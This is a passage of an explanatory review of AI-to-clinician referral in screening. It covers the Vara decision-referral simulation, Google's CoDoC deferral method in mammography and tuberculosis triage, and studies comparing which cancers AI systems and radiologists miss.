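### Cancers that both radiologists missed

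The German data include only screen-detected cancers, so a cancer that both radiologists missed could not appear in them, either as a cancer or as a normal exam. The study can therefore count misses that the AI shares with one reader, but not those it shares with both. For the same reason, the 87.2% is the share of cancers detected by double reading that one reader found. A second reader found the remaining 12.8%.

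It follows that both readers found about 74% of the cancers and only one reader found the other 26%. (Vara's *Decision Referral*, the maker's plain-language guide, gives 69% as the share that only one radiologist finds. This looks like a slip, since the average sensitivity of 84.4% on the same page implies that 69% is the share that both find.)

The programme had therefore already found, through its second reader, every cancer that the simulated safety net recovered. The results show that a radiologist combined with the AI would do better than a radiologist alone, but not that a programme with double reading would find more cancers.

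Leibig and colleagues suggest that both readers could use the scheme, which would save more human reading than replacing one of them with AI. On these data, that change could only reduce the number of cancers found. Double reading finds all of them by construction, so the safety net could not add any, while the filter would clear about 3% of them for both readers. Any gain in detection would have to come from cancers outside the data, and the researchers say that a study of two readers using the scheme should include interval cancers.

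Some of the same team soon tried this in *Can an AI-based decision referral approach improve the overall sensitivity* (Bunk, Byng and colleagues, 2022), which added 2,396 interval cancers to 2,105 screen-detected ones. In their simulation, the programme's double reading found only 59.7% of all the cancers. Referral raised this by 3.9 points, or about a tenth of the cancers the programme had missed. The filter was set to clear 2% of screen-detected cancers, and the safety net to flag 1% of normal exams. At the same safety-net setting, *AI-based prevention of interval cancers in a national mammography screening program* (Byng, 2022) reports that the AI located 103 of the 374 interval cancers that counted as overlooked on the earlier mammogram.

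Leaving interval cancers out also makes the AI look better at ranking exams. A later version of the software had an AUROC of 0.974 in Norway when Hovda and colleagues counted only screen-detected cancers, and 0.921 when they added the interval cancers. The German figure of 0.951 would presumably fall too if interval cancers were included.

Simulations that use double reading as the baseline have given mixed results. In the same month as the German study, Lauritzen, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues published a similar simulation on 114,421 Danish women, *An Artificial Intelligence-based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer*, using another company's software. The AI cleared low-scoring exams and recalled women with very high scores, and two radiologists read the rest. With interval cancers included, the scheme detected 779 of 1,118 cancers, compared with 791 for double reading. Specificity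 rose from 98.1% to 98.6%, false alarms fell by a quarter, and radiologists had 62.6% fewer exams to read. The scheme saved about as much reading as the German one but detected no more cancers than double reading, though the researchers had set the upper cut-off to match the radiologists' sensitivity rather than exceed it.

The simulation by Fisches found a gain for whole screening programmes. In Germany, referral would have raised detection from 6.32 to 6.85 cancers per 1,000 exams and lowered recalls from 4.11 to 3.55 per 100. On a much smaller Swedish set, detection would have risen by 17.7%. In the British data, it would have risen from 8.19 to 8.59 per 1,000, but the margin of error around the higher figure ran from 8.12 to 9.06, so there may have been no improvement. The Swedish and British results are a harder test because the software was trained on German exams.

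The original study's selection of women is also open to doubt. Sossavi and colleagues rated it at high risk of bias because it excluded a sizeable share of routine exams. Some were excluded because of the rule that a normal exam needs a clear follow-up. Leibig and colleagues reply that they accepted follow-up as late as four and a half years after the exam, which keeps in many women who skip a round. They concede that the rule may still leave out women at their last screen, at age 69, and women who stopped attending. It is hard to say in which direction this would bias the results.

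### Radiologists who never saw the AI's answers

The simulation also assumes that radiologists accept everything the AI suggests, including normal labels on exams with cancer and false alerts on healthy women. Leibig and colleagues assumed this to avoid guessing how people react to an AI's answer. They argue that real oversight could improve on their figures, because radiologists could correct some of the AI's errors.

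But she can also reject a correct alert. The researchers accept this but say that the algorithm cannot directly be held accountable for it, and they ask makers to train users and monitor the results. That may assign blame fairly, but the programme still misses the cancer. In the results table, the safety net adds 3.8 to 4.8 points of sensitivity and the filter removes 1.2 to 2.2. Sensitivity would therefore stay above the radiologist's own if she accepted at least roughly a third to a half of the alerts on cancers she had missed, provided nothing else changed.

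The radiologist's decisions might well change with the filter in place. The simulation reuses decisions that radiologists made when they read every exam, and most of those exams were plainly normal. With the filter, she would read only the remaining 37% of exams, which would contain about 97% of the cancers, so cancer would be more than two and a half times as common in her queue. Leibig and colleagues describe the cancer rate among referred exams as similar to that of the whole population, but this can only be true of the exams between the two cut-offs, and in practice she would also read the high-scoring ones. The old decisions cannot show how she would judge exams in such a queue.

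The researchers say that only a prospective study, which follows radiologists as they work with the AI, can answer these questions. Vara has since put the scheme to use at twelve German sites. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* (2026) reports that the company now has European certification for software that clears plainly normal exams without any radiologist reading them, which was part of the simulation's central assumption. At least one radiologist must still read all remaining exams, so automatic decisions on high-scoring exams still happen only in simulation.

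### The maker's part in the study

Vara paid for the study by Leibig and colleagues and employed four of its six authors. The company helped collect and analyse the data and prepare the paper, and in its own summary it describes the work as "commissioned". The authors say that the two of them not employed by Vara controlled the data throughout and made the final decision to publish. They released the code and data that reproduce their tables, so outsiders can check the referral scheme's calculations, but they did not release the code for building the AI, which they say is too entangled with the commercial product.

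The Norwegian data are a better check than any of these assurances. Hovda and colleagues, who work in Norwegian hospitals, universities and the national cancer registry, tested a later version of the software on more than a million Norwegian exams. The 2% of exams with the highest scores contained 76% of the screen-detected cancers, so the software's ability to rank such cancers evidently does not depend on Vara's choice of data. But they did not simulate how one radiologist would perform with and without referral, so the gains of 2.6 and 1.0 points still come only from the company's own analysis.

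## A system that learns when to hand a case to clinicians

Leibig and colleagues chose their cut-offs by trying sixteen pairs for one company's software in one country's screening programme. Researchers at Google and DeepMind wanted a method that could fit a referral rule to any diagnostic AI, using only records of past cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes their method, CoDoC. They tested it on breast screening and tuberculosis. In the tuberculosis test, five commercial AI systems judged the same X-rays, and referral improved only three of them.

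CoDoC is a form of learning to defer that leaves the AI itself unchanged, so it works with finished products that a hospital may not retrain. It also doesn't need the images. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), by two of the researchers, reports that a few hundred past cases are typically enough to fit the rule.

### From past cases to a referral rule

For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score between 0 and 1, the opinion a clinician gave without the AI, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. The hospital sets a cut-off score, θ, above which the AI's answer is "disease".

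CoDoC sorts the cases into four groups: people with the disease the clinician found, people with the disease she missed, healthy people she flagged, and healthy people she cleared. For each group, it estimates how the AI's scores are distributed. These four distributions and the sizes of the groups determine whether the AI or the clinician does better at any given score.

At a score above θ, the AI answers "disease", so it disagrees with the clinician only when she says "healthy". In those disagreements, the AI is right about the people with the disease and she is right about the healthy ones. Below θ, they disagree only when she says "disease", and then she is right about the sick and the AI about the healthy. With λ, a number between 0 and 1, as the weight on sensitivity, the AI's advantage at score z is

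above θ: λ × (share of sick people who score z and whom she misses) − (1 − λ) × (share of healthy people who score z and whom she clears)

below θ: (1 − λ) × (share of healthy people who score z and whom she flags) − λ × (share of sick people who score z and whom she finds)

CoDoC uses the AI's answer when the advantage is positive and refers the case to the clinician when it is negative. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that this is the best possible rule based on the score if the four distributions are correct.

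Suppose a hospital has records of 100 people with a disease and 1,000 without it, and gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. Each missed case lowers sensitivity by 1 percentage point and each false alarm lowers specificity by 0.1 points, so one missed case counts as much as ten false alarms. Suppose also that the AI labels a case "disease" if its score is above 0.2.

| AI's score | People with the disease (clinician finds) | People without it (clinician flags) | AI's advantage, in false alarms | Who decides |
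|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 8 (2) | 700 (60) | 60 − 10 × 2 = +40 | AI |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 22 (17) | 220 (50) | 10 × 5 − 170 = −120 | Clinician |
| Above 0.6 | 70 (58) | 80 (50) | 10 × 12 − 30 = +90 | AI |

In the middle band, the AI finds 5 sick people whom the clinician would miss, but it also flags 170 healthy people whom she would clear. Referring these cases to her gives the combined system a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 87%, compared with 77% and 84% for the clinician alone and 92% and 70% for the AI alone. Raising the AI's cut-off to 0.6 would change its sensitivity to 70% and its specificity to 92%, but the average of the two would stay at 81%, below the combined system's 87%.

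Real scores are continuous rather than grouped in bands, so CoDoC has to estimate where along the scale the advantage switches between the clinician and the AI. A direct search would try many cut-offs on the past cases and keep the one that gave the best result. But when there are few sick people, the gaps between their scores are wide. If only the clinician was right about a case that scored 0.40, and only the AI was right about the next disagreement, at 0.60, every cut-off between the two fits the records equally well. A new patient who scores 0.50 would go to the clinician under some of these cut-offs but not others.

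CoDoC first smooths the data with kernel density estimation, which replaces each observed score with a small bump and adds the bumps together. The resulting curves have no gaps, so the advantage changes sign at a definite point. The bumps must be wide enough to bridge accidental gaps but narrow enough to preserve real differences. The researchers chose the width by checking results on a separate set of cases. With plenty of data, smoothing and direct search gave almost the same results. On a set of New York mammograms with only 26 cancers for fitting the rule, smoothing did better on new exams.

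### Breast screening in Britain and the United States

The British test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The long follow-up includes interval cancers, which the German simulation left out, so a referral scheme could outperform double reading. As in the simulation, the AI's answer was final on every exam it did not refer, including those with high scores.

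The researchers fitted CoDoC once with double reading as the human assessment and once with only the first reader's. They also tried settings that favoured either sensitivity or specificity.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
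| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |

In the main result, CoDoC with double reading produced 25% fewer false positives at the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' work by 66%, from 2.1 readings per woman to 0.7. The specificities in the third row imply a reduction in false positives closer to 20%, or about 200 women, so the 25% may come from a slightly different setting. Dvijotham and Cemgil write that the scheme achieved this without missing any true positives, but that can only refer to the total, because a scheme can miss some cancers that double reading found and make up for them by finding others.

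At the setting that favours sensitivity, CoDoC would find about 14 more cancers than double reading and raise about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues class its specificity as "non-inferior" because their test allows a drop of up to 5 percentage points. That margin is very loose for screening, since a 5-point drop would mean 50 extra false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women, and double reading raises only 39 in total.

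They also suggest that CoDoC could replace double reading with a single reader who sees only 15% of the exams, and they call this more accurate. But in the table it is less sensitive and more specific than double reading: it would miss about 13 more of the 414 cancers and avoid about 100 false alarms. A programme with too few radiologists might accept that trade.

CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every radiologist whose decisions had not been used to fit it. It also referred more of the women over 70, for whom the AI raised many more false alarms than the reader did. CoDoC had no information about age, but the AI's scores alone reflected some of its weakness with this group. CoDoC recovered only part of the lost specificity, however, and did not do better than the reader for these women.

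The US test, at NYU Langone Health in New York, compared CoDoC with a single radiologist's reading of each exam. The AI system, built by other developers, was much worse than the radiologists, with a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 70.0%, compared with their 96.7% and 84.5%. CoDoC kept sensitivity at 96.7% and raised specificity to 90.9%, while radiologists read fewer than half of the exams. The test included only 30 cancers, of which CoDoC and the radiologists each detected 29 and the AI alone detected 26, so it provides little evidence about cancer detection. The gain in specificity is much more certain because it comes from about 7,000 women without cancer.

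The other American test, at a community screening centre, had 174 cancers among 8,981 exams. Google's developers had not trained their AI on women from this centre, and it did worse there than in Britain. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 50.0% and a specificity of 88.0%, and the AI had 48.3% and 86.3%. CoDoC could either raise specificity to 91.2% with no loss of sensitivity, or raise sensitivity to 56.9% with specificity at 87.5%. The second option would detect 12 more cancers than the radiologists did, with a margin of error from about 1 to 23. With CoDoC, radiologists read 55% fewer exams. The researchers had fitted the rule to other women from the same centre, and they report that as few as 40 local cases were enough for some improvement.

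*Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023), another abstract of the work, also reports a test on lung cancer scans, in which referral reduced false positives by 11% and clinicians' reading by 93%. Google paid for the research and employed most of the researchers.

### Tuberculosis triage with five commercial systems

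Tuberculosis programmes often use a chest X-ray to decide who needs Xpert, a sputum test that detects the bacteria's genetic material. A false alarm therefore means an unnecessary Xpert test. The data came from three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where 23,954 people aged 15 or older had both an X-ray and an Xpert test between 2014 and 2016. Three radiologists read the X-rays, and the Xpert results made it possible to check both their judgements and the AI's scores.

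*Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)* (2020) had already used such data to compare five commercial products with each other and with radiologists. None of the manufacturers had trained their systems at these centres. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted CoDoC separately to each product on half the people and tested it on the other half. They identify the manufacturers only by number.

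The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

| Manufacturer | AI alone: sensitivity, specificity | With CoDoC: sensitivity, specificity | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9%, 65.6% | 90.5%, 68.3% | −0.4 | +2.7 |
| 2 | 89.5%, 62.5% | 89.3%, 64.2% | −0.2 | +1.7 |
| 3 | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% | −0.5 | +5.0 |
| 4 | 91.9%, 67.9% | 90.6%, 70.8% | −1.3 | +2.9 |
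| 5 | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% | −1.0 | +2.6 |

According to the study, CoDoC improved the first three systems, with 5% to 15% fewer false positives, but did not improve the two strongest, systems 4 and 5. Specificity rose by as much for those two as for system 1, but their sensitivity fell by at least a point. Any AI can trade sensitivity for specificity by raising its own cut-off, without a radiologist. Referral is useful only if the combined system does better than the AI alone could at any cut-off, and for systems 4 and 5 it barely did.

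Accuracy alone doesn't explain how much a system gained from referral. Systems 2 and 3 and the radiologists were all almost equally accurate, but referral raised specificity by 1.7 points for system 2 and 5.0 points for system 3. The radiologists' answers were the same in both cases. Either they corrected more of system 3's errors, or system 3's scores better indicated where its errors were.

The gains also required a lot of human work. With system 3, radiologists would read about 263 of every 1,000 X-rays to avoid at most 50 unnecessary Xpert tests, or at least five readings per avoided test. With system 2, they would read about 270 to avoid at most 17 tests, or at least sixteen readings per avoided test. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the local cost of a test and of a radiologist's time. In a country with few radiologists, it might be better to use system 2 without them.

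### The best result a score could give

CoDoC might have failed with systems 4 and 5 because Dvijotham and colleagues fitted it badly or had too few cases. To rule this out, they gave it an unfair advantage. They fitted the rule on the test data itself, so differences between past and future cases could not affect it, and they allowed up to ten separate score ranges in which the radiologist would decide.

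Even then, the combined system did hardly better than systems 4 and 5 alone. A rule fitted without the answers should do no better than one fitted with them, so the researchers concluded that no rule based on the AI's confidence score could have helped much. For the other three systems, the same test showed clear room for improvement, and CoDoC had achieved some of that improvement on data not used to fit it.

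This test needs the limit of ten ranges because without it a rule could memorise the answers. Nearly every X-ray may have a slightly different score, so a rule with unlimited ranges could put a tiny range around each case that only the radiologist got right. It would then reach the ceiling, the accuracy of a perfect rule. Ten ranges and about 12,000 people leave little opportunity for memorising, but some can still occur, so the bound is probably a little too high. A result showing no room for improvement is therefore more reliable than one showing a small amount.

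A referral rule can fail in this way because the radiologists would correct very few of the AI's errors, or because they could correct many but the score doesn't show which ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI flags people in three bands of scores. In each band, referral would miss 8 sick people whom only the AI finds, and missing them counts as much as 80 false alarms. The table gives the number of healthy people in each band whom the radiologist would correctly clear.

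| | Low band | Middle band | High band | Best gain from a score-based rule | Gain from a perfect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few corrections | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Many corrections, spread evenly | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 210 |
| Many corrections, mostly in one band | 150 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 210 |

In the first two rows, referring any band does more harm than good, and the upper-bound test would show no possible gain. But in the second row the radiologist can correct 210 of the AI's errors, and a rule that uses more information than the score might find them. Unlike the upper bound, the human-only-correct share distinguishes the two rows.

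For two of the five systems, the test by Dvijotham and colleagues therefore shows only that the scores could not be used to detect complementarity. It doesn't support their claim that these systems showed none, or their suggestion that radiologists checking the systems would be unlikely to notice errors.

The overall accuracies leave both explanations open. System 5 wrongly flagged 30.9% of the people without tuberculosis, and the radiologists wrongly flagged 37.6%. If these errors overlapped about as much as the missed cancers did in the Korean screening data, with φ near 0.4, then for every 1,000 people without tuberculosis, the radiologists would have correctly cleared about 100 of the 309 whom system 5 wrongly flagged. If the errors overlapped as fully as possible, the radiologists would have cleared none of them. Counting who was right on each X-ray would settle the question, and the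 researchers promised to release the AI scores, radiologists' opinions and true results needed to do so.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (2025) gives the missing counts for another tuberculosis system. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues ran the software on X-rays of 93,319 patients in Yichang, China, and compared its results with the reports radiologists had written at the time. Of 273 confirmed cases, the AI flagged 229 and the radiologists 70. The AI had flagged all 70 of those, and both missed the other 44, so no referral rule could have found more tuberculosis than the AI did alone.

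Deferring to the radiologists on everyone the AI flagged would have corrected 12,718 of its 13,286 false alarms, but it would also have missed 159 of the 229 patients whom the AI correctly flagged. The radiologists reported tuberculosis so rarely that the lack of a report was weak evidence that a patient didn't have it.

Referral would have added little even where it looks most promising. The AI flagged any X-ray scoring above 0.35. If radiologists had decided the 8,897 X-rays scoring between 0.35 and 0.75, and the AI had decided those above, the AI would still have found 189 of the 273 tuberculosis cases, with 4,429 false alarms. The radiologists had suspected tuberculosis in only 109 of the 8,897, so they could have changed the result only slightly. Raising the AI's cut-off to 0.75 would have achieved nearly the same result without anyone reading those X-rays.

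The figures may understate how well these radiologists spotted disease. Jiang and colleagues counted a detection only if the report's conclusion used a term for active tuberculosis, so a report that described a suspicious infection and advised more tests would count as a miss. The patients had also come to clinics with symptoms, and their doctors weren't using the X-ray only to look for tuberculosis.

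*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, by Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), tested rules that can use more than a score. The researchers used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists and an AI had checked for 14 conditions. The AI was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists 91.9%. An ordinary learned rule for choosing between them did no better than the AI alone, at 92.0%. The researchers think the rule fitted chance patterns in a small dataset. When they added a third option, a radiologist who had seen the AI's answer, accuracy rose to 97.5%.

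The best version of that larger system did equally well when it knew only which condition was in question. It could then only choose the same decision-maker every time for a given condition, so most of the useful information was about which conditions each one judged well. A score-based rule can miss this if the AI is equally confident about conditions it judges well and badly. The size of the gain needs confirmation, though, because the dataset is small and the researchers pooled the opinions of different radiologists into one. On two larger sets of X-rays, Sun and colleagues found that the ordinary rule did beat both the AI and the radiologists, but they had simulated the AI's answers and made its strengths vary by condition, which built in differences that a referral rule could use.

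The products have also changed since the Dhaka test. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (2026) covers seven systems in seven countries, using X-rays of adults with a cough of at least two weeks. The result for systems 4 and 5 came from particular software versions paired with particular radiologists. A new version may make fewer errors that people can correct, or give scores that better identify those errors, so a hospital would need to repeat the upper-bound test after an update.

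*Answer or Defer?* (2026) warns that rules like CoDoC's may shift when the proportion of sick people changes. CoDoC should be less vulnerable to this than many such rules because it estimates the scores of sick and healthy people separately. A change in their proportions alone therefore doesn't move the scores at which the advantage switches between the AI and the clinicians. Those switching points do move when the kind of patient changes. For example, if a new clinic sees people at an earlier stage of tuberculosis, the AI's scores and the radiologists' mistakes may both differ from those in the records.

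CoDoC's evaluation, like the German simulation, was entirely retrospective, so it assumes that a clinician would give the same opinion on a case after learning that the AI had referred it. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model.

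## Which cancers AI and radiologists miss

The counts so far show how many cancers only the AI or only the radiologists find, but not what kinds of tumours these are or why both miss some cancers.

### Cancers on which AI and radiologists disagree

*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examines such cancers most closely. The study used 1,829 mammograms from six European centres, 421 of them with cancer. In earlier studies, 39 radiologists had read these images without AI, with an average of about five readers per exam. The researchers ran a commercial AI system on the images, counted any score above 10% as a recall, and picked out the cancers on which the AI and the human readings disagreed. They excluded eight because of damaged files or doubt about which breast had the tumour. That left 15 cancers that the AI had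 missed and 11 that people had missed. Fourteen radiologists from nine countries then described all 26 without knowing whether the AI or people had missed them.

| | Missed by the AI (15 cancers) | Missed by people (11 cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Median size | 9 mm | 21 mm |
| Descriptions with no visible lesion | 29% | 16% |
| Descriptions of the lesion as very visible | 17% | 26% |
| Descriptions with suspicious calcifications | 14% | 29% |
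| Descriptions as very likely malignant | 20% | 32% |
| Cancers in dense breasts, as measured by the AI | 5 of 15 | 8 of 11 |

The cancers that people missed were larger and, in hindsight, more suspicious than those the AI missed. The researchers suggest that people had mostly overlooked these tumours or mistaken their calcifications for harmless ones, whereas the AI had scored its missed cancers too low, sometimes only just below the cut-off. If so, an alert would help people catch the cancers they miss, and a lower cut-off would help the AI catch more of its own but would also cause more false alarms.

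The cancers that AI missed and those that radiologists missed also had a lot in common. Masses were the most frequent finding in both groups, at about 41% of descriptions. The radiologists describing the lesions chose "indistinct" in only 12% of descriptions of the AI's misses and 19% of the human ones, although the study reports that the missed lesions were often hard to see, irregular in shape or indistinct at the margins. These radiologists seldom agreed with each other, so their descriptions would be a weak basis for a referral rule. Their agreement beyond chance on how likely a lesion was to be malignant was 0.16 for the AI's misses and 0.05 for the human ones, where 1 means complete agreement.

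The sample is also very small, and 10 of the 11 human misses came from one hospital in Padua, which the researchers could not explain. They describe a cancer as missed by people if at least one reader had cleared it. With several readers for each of 421 cancers, that rule should have produced far more than 11 misses, so the actual selection must have been narrower. One radiologist measured the tumours at the spot where most readers had pointed, and the test of the size difference appears to count two views of each tumour as separate measurements. The exam collections also had a high proportion of cancers, and the original readers had recalled more than 40% of the exams, so their misses may not resemble those in ordinary screening.

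Larger collections of cancers support the finding on calcifications better than the one on size. Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, tested the same company's software on 105 cancers from a screening programme in Istanbul. The cancers it found had a median size of 13 mm and those it missed 15 mm, a difference that chance could easily explain. But it missed 16 of the 84 cancers with calcifications, compared with 13 of the 21 without. This fits the German simulation, in which referral improved sensitivity more for calcifications than for masses.

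*Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* (Waugh, Evans and colleagues, 2023), a Melbourne study, found three invasive cancers, measuring 10 to 29 mm, that radiologists had detected and a different AI system had missed. The largest was hidden in dense tissue, but the image also showed a swollen lymph node in the armpit, and both radiologists recalled the woman. The AI scored the exam 7 out of 10, apparently because it did not connect the node with the breast.

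Dense tissue makes cancers harder to detect for both AI and radiologists. The Padua cases suggest that it may affect radiologists more, but in Istanbul the AI missed 19 of 57 cancers in the two densest categories, compared with 10 of 48 in the other two. That difference could be due to chance because the numbers are so small.

### Interval cancers in hindsight

Interval cancers are a good place to look for shared misses because radiologists have, by definition, already cleared every one of them. Experts can go back to the screening images and sort these cancers into classes. A *true negative* shows nothing suspicious at the site of the later tumour. *Minimal signs* means that the site shows something subtle, which a competent reader could reasonably have left alone. A *false negative* shows a sign that should have led to a recall. (The names are confusing, since in the ordinary statistical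 sense every interval cancer is a false negative of screening.)

The proportions depend on how the experts review the exams. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) reviewed 429 interval cancers from southern Sweden. Two radiologists, who knew that every woman had developed cancer, classed 61% as true negatives, 26% as minimal signs and 13% as false negatives. Reviewers who know this tend to find more signs than they would in routine reading. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes an Italian review that avoided this problem by having three experts blindly read 130 exams from women with interval cancers, mixed with normal exams. None of the experts recalled the woman in 55% of the cancer cases, only one did in 24%, and the remaining 22% counted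 as missed. In both reviews, more than half of the cancers had shown nothing that the experts would act on.

Three studies report how often AI flagged the earlier mammograms. All used versions of Transpara, software that scores exams from 1 to 10. Lång and colleagues and Waugh and colleagues counted exams as flagged only if they scored 10, as about a tenth of all exams do. The third study, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, examined women in Bergen, and the table includes its scores of 8 to 10.

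| Interval cancers | AI flagged, nothing visible to experts | AI flagged, visible in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Sweden, 429 | 47 of 260 (18%) | 96 of 169 (57%) |
| Melbourne, 12 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 9 |
| Bergen, 46 | 7 of 19 (37%) | 20 of 27 (74%) |

The two kinds of visible cancer, false negatives and those with minimal signs, also differ, though less. In Melbourne, the AI flagged all 5 false negatives but only 2 of the 4 cancers with minimal signs. In Bergen, it flagged 7 of 8 false negatives and 13 of 19 cancers with minimal signs. The median scores in Sweden were 9.7 for false negatives, 9.0 for minimal signs and 6.7 for true negatives. The AI generally gives an interval cancer a higher score when radiologists can see it too.

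In Sweden, the AI also correctly located 83 of the 96 visible cancers it flagged. Lång and colleagues therefore estimate that it could have prevented at most 19% of the interval cancers, and only if the programme had acted on the highest-scoring tenth of exams, about three times as many as it recalled. The estimate falls to 11% if the AI flags 4% of exams, and to under 5% if it flags 1%. In Bergen, the AI located 5 of the 8 false negatives and 10 of the 19 cancers with minimal signs, but only 1 of the 19 true negatives.

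Another Norwegian review suggests that AI may be able to detect some of the cancers that radiologists class as true negatives. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* covers 120 interval cancers to which an earlier version of the software had given a score of 10. The AI had marked the right place in 93 of them, and the radiologists classed 37 of those 93 as true negatives. That label means the radiologists saw no sign of cancer, so the software may have picked up something they could not. Some of the matches may be luck, though, because the mark was correct in both X-ray views only 21% of the time for the true negatives and the faintest signs, compared with 48% for clearer signs. It's also unclear what a radiologist should do with an alert about tissue that looks normal to her even after she knows the outcome.

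### Why both sides miss the same cancer

Lång and colleagues judged that AI could not have helped with 346 of the 429 Swedish interval cancers. In 260 of these (75%), the experts saw nothing on the screening image. Some of the tumours were probably too small to see at the time or had not yet formed. In Bergen, 17 of the 19 cancers classed as true negatives were found more than a year after the screen. Dense tissue may have hidden others, since 80% of the Swedish women had dense breasts.

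The remaining 86 Swedish cancers did show some sign on the image, but both the radiologists and the AI failed to use it. The AI gave 73 of these cancers a score below 10, and gave the other 13 a score of 10 without marking the tumour.

An Australian study suggests that some tumours are harder for both radiologists and AI to detect. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, collected 729 cancers that a programme with double reading had found. Every woman had an earlier mammogram that two radiologists had passed as normal. Experts later judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible on that earlier mammogram and should have led to action. The better of two AI models detected 83% of these overlooked cancers and 90% of the others.

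The study can't show how many overlooked cancers AI would have caught in time, so it doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that adding AI to double reading could catch more than 82% of the cancers double reading now misses. The same model also detected almost nine in ten of the cancers that had been invisible on the earlier mammogram, so it must have been reading the later one, on which radiologists had found the cancer too. Tumours that radiologists had once overlooked were still harder for AI to detect at the next exam. Small size doesn't fully explain this, because the model found 88% of all tumours up to 2 cm. The model also did worse on cancers that two radiologists outlined differently, even though both knew a tumour was present.

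The training data may add to the overlap. A network learns what cancer looks like from labelled images, and the cancer labels mostly exist because a radiologist became suspicious and ordered a biopsy. At least 729 of the 856 cancers that Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues used to adapt their models were labelled this way. If radiologists overlook a faint sign and nobody links the exam to a later diagnosis, the image may enter the training set as normal, and the network learns that such signs are harmless. Developers can remove many of these errors by accepting an exam as normal only if a later screen is also clear, as Leibig and colleagues did, but the network still gets few examples of the overlooked cancers labelled as cancer.

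None of these studies measures how much the labels matter. A direct test would be to train the same network twice, once with and once without earlier mammograms from women who had interval cancers, labelling those mammograms as cancer, and compare which cancers each version misses. Better labels can help only where the image contains some sign of cancer, and experts judged that a quarter of the shared misses in Sweden did. That share could be larger if software can learn to use signs that experts don't see.

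### The full count of agreements and misses

Calculating φ, the error correlation, requires counts of the cancers that both AI and radiologists caught, both missed, only AI caught and only radiologists caught. Van Winkel and colleagues selected only cases where the two disagreed, so neither φ nor a ceiling can be calculated from their 26 cancers. The Swedish and Bergen reviews include only cancers that radiologists had missed, so φ is undefined because the radiologists' results don't vary. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues included only cancers that the screening programme eventually found.

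The studies from Melbourne and Istanbul do give all four counts, and in both, two radiologists read each scan and a third settles disagreements. Waugh and colleagues also followed the women through their next screening round, so the Melbourne figures depend on which later cancers count as misses.

| Cancers counted | Both find | Only radiologists find | Only AI finds | Both miss | φ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
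| Melbourne, found at the screen or within two years, 66 | 51 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 0.43 | 92% |
| Melbourne, visible at the screen, at least in hindsight, 67 | 51 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 0.40 | 93% |
| Melbourne, all including the next screening round, 82 | 51 | 3 | 9 | 19 | 0.67 | 77% |
| Istanbul, 105 | 57 | 11 | 19 | 18 | 0.35 | 83% |

The radiologists' and the AI's answers don't change across the three Melbourne rows. Adding the 15 cancers with no visible sign raises φ from 0.40 to 0.67 and lowers the ceiling by 16 percentage points. Much of the correlation between human and AI errors may therefore come from cancers that the mammogram doesn't show, and studies with different follow-up will report different correlations for the same readers. Twelve of those 15 cancers were found only at the next screen, and it's debatable whether anybody missed them.

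The top row is the most comparable to the earlier figures from Norway (0.58 at the 10% setting) and Korea (0.39). It has one advantage over the Norwegian count. The radiologists recalled 9.7% of the women and the AI flagged 10.6%, so neither gained much by flagging more women. But these women were at their first screen, and the numbers are tiny. In the second row, if the AI had caught two of the five cancers that both missed, φ would fall to 0.24.

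The Istanbul figures overstate the AI's accuracy because Seker and colleagues chose the cut-off that best separated cancers from normal exams in the same data. They could also retrieve fewer than a quarter of the programme's mammograms from an outdated archive. In this sample, radiologists alone found 65% of cancers, the AI alone found 72%, and a perfect referral rule would have raised detection to 83%.

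Using a different AI changes these numbers only modestly. Hovda and colleagues compare their system with another commercial one that researchers had tested on a nearly identical set of Norwegian exams. The 10% of exams that their system scored highest included 38% of the interval cancers, compared with 45% for the other system. With both systems, more than half of the cancers that the radiologists had missed were outside the top 10%.

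### Looking with something other than a mammogram

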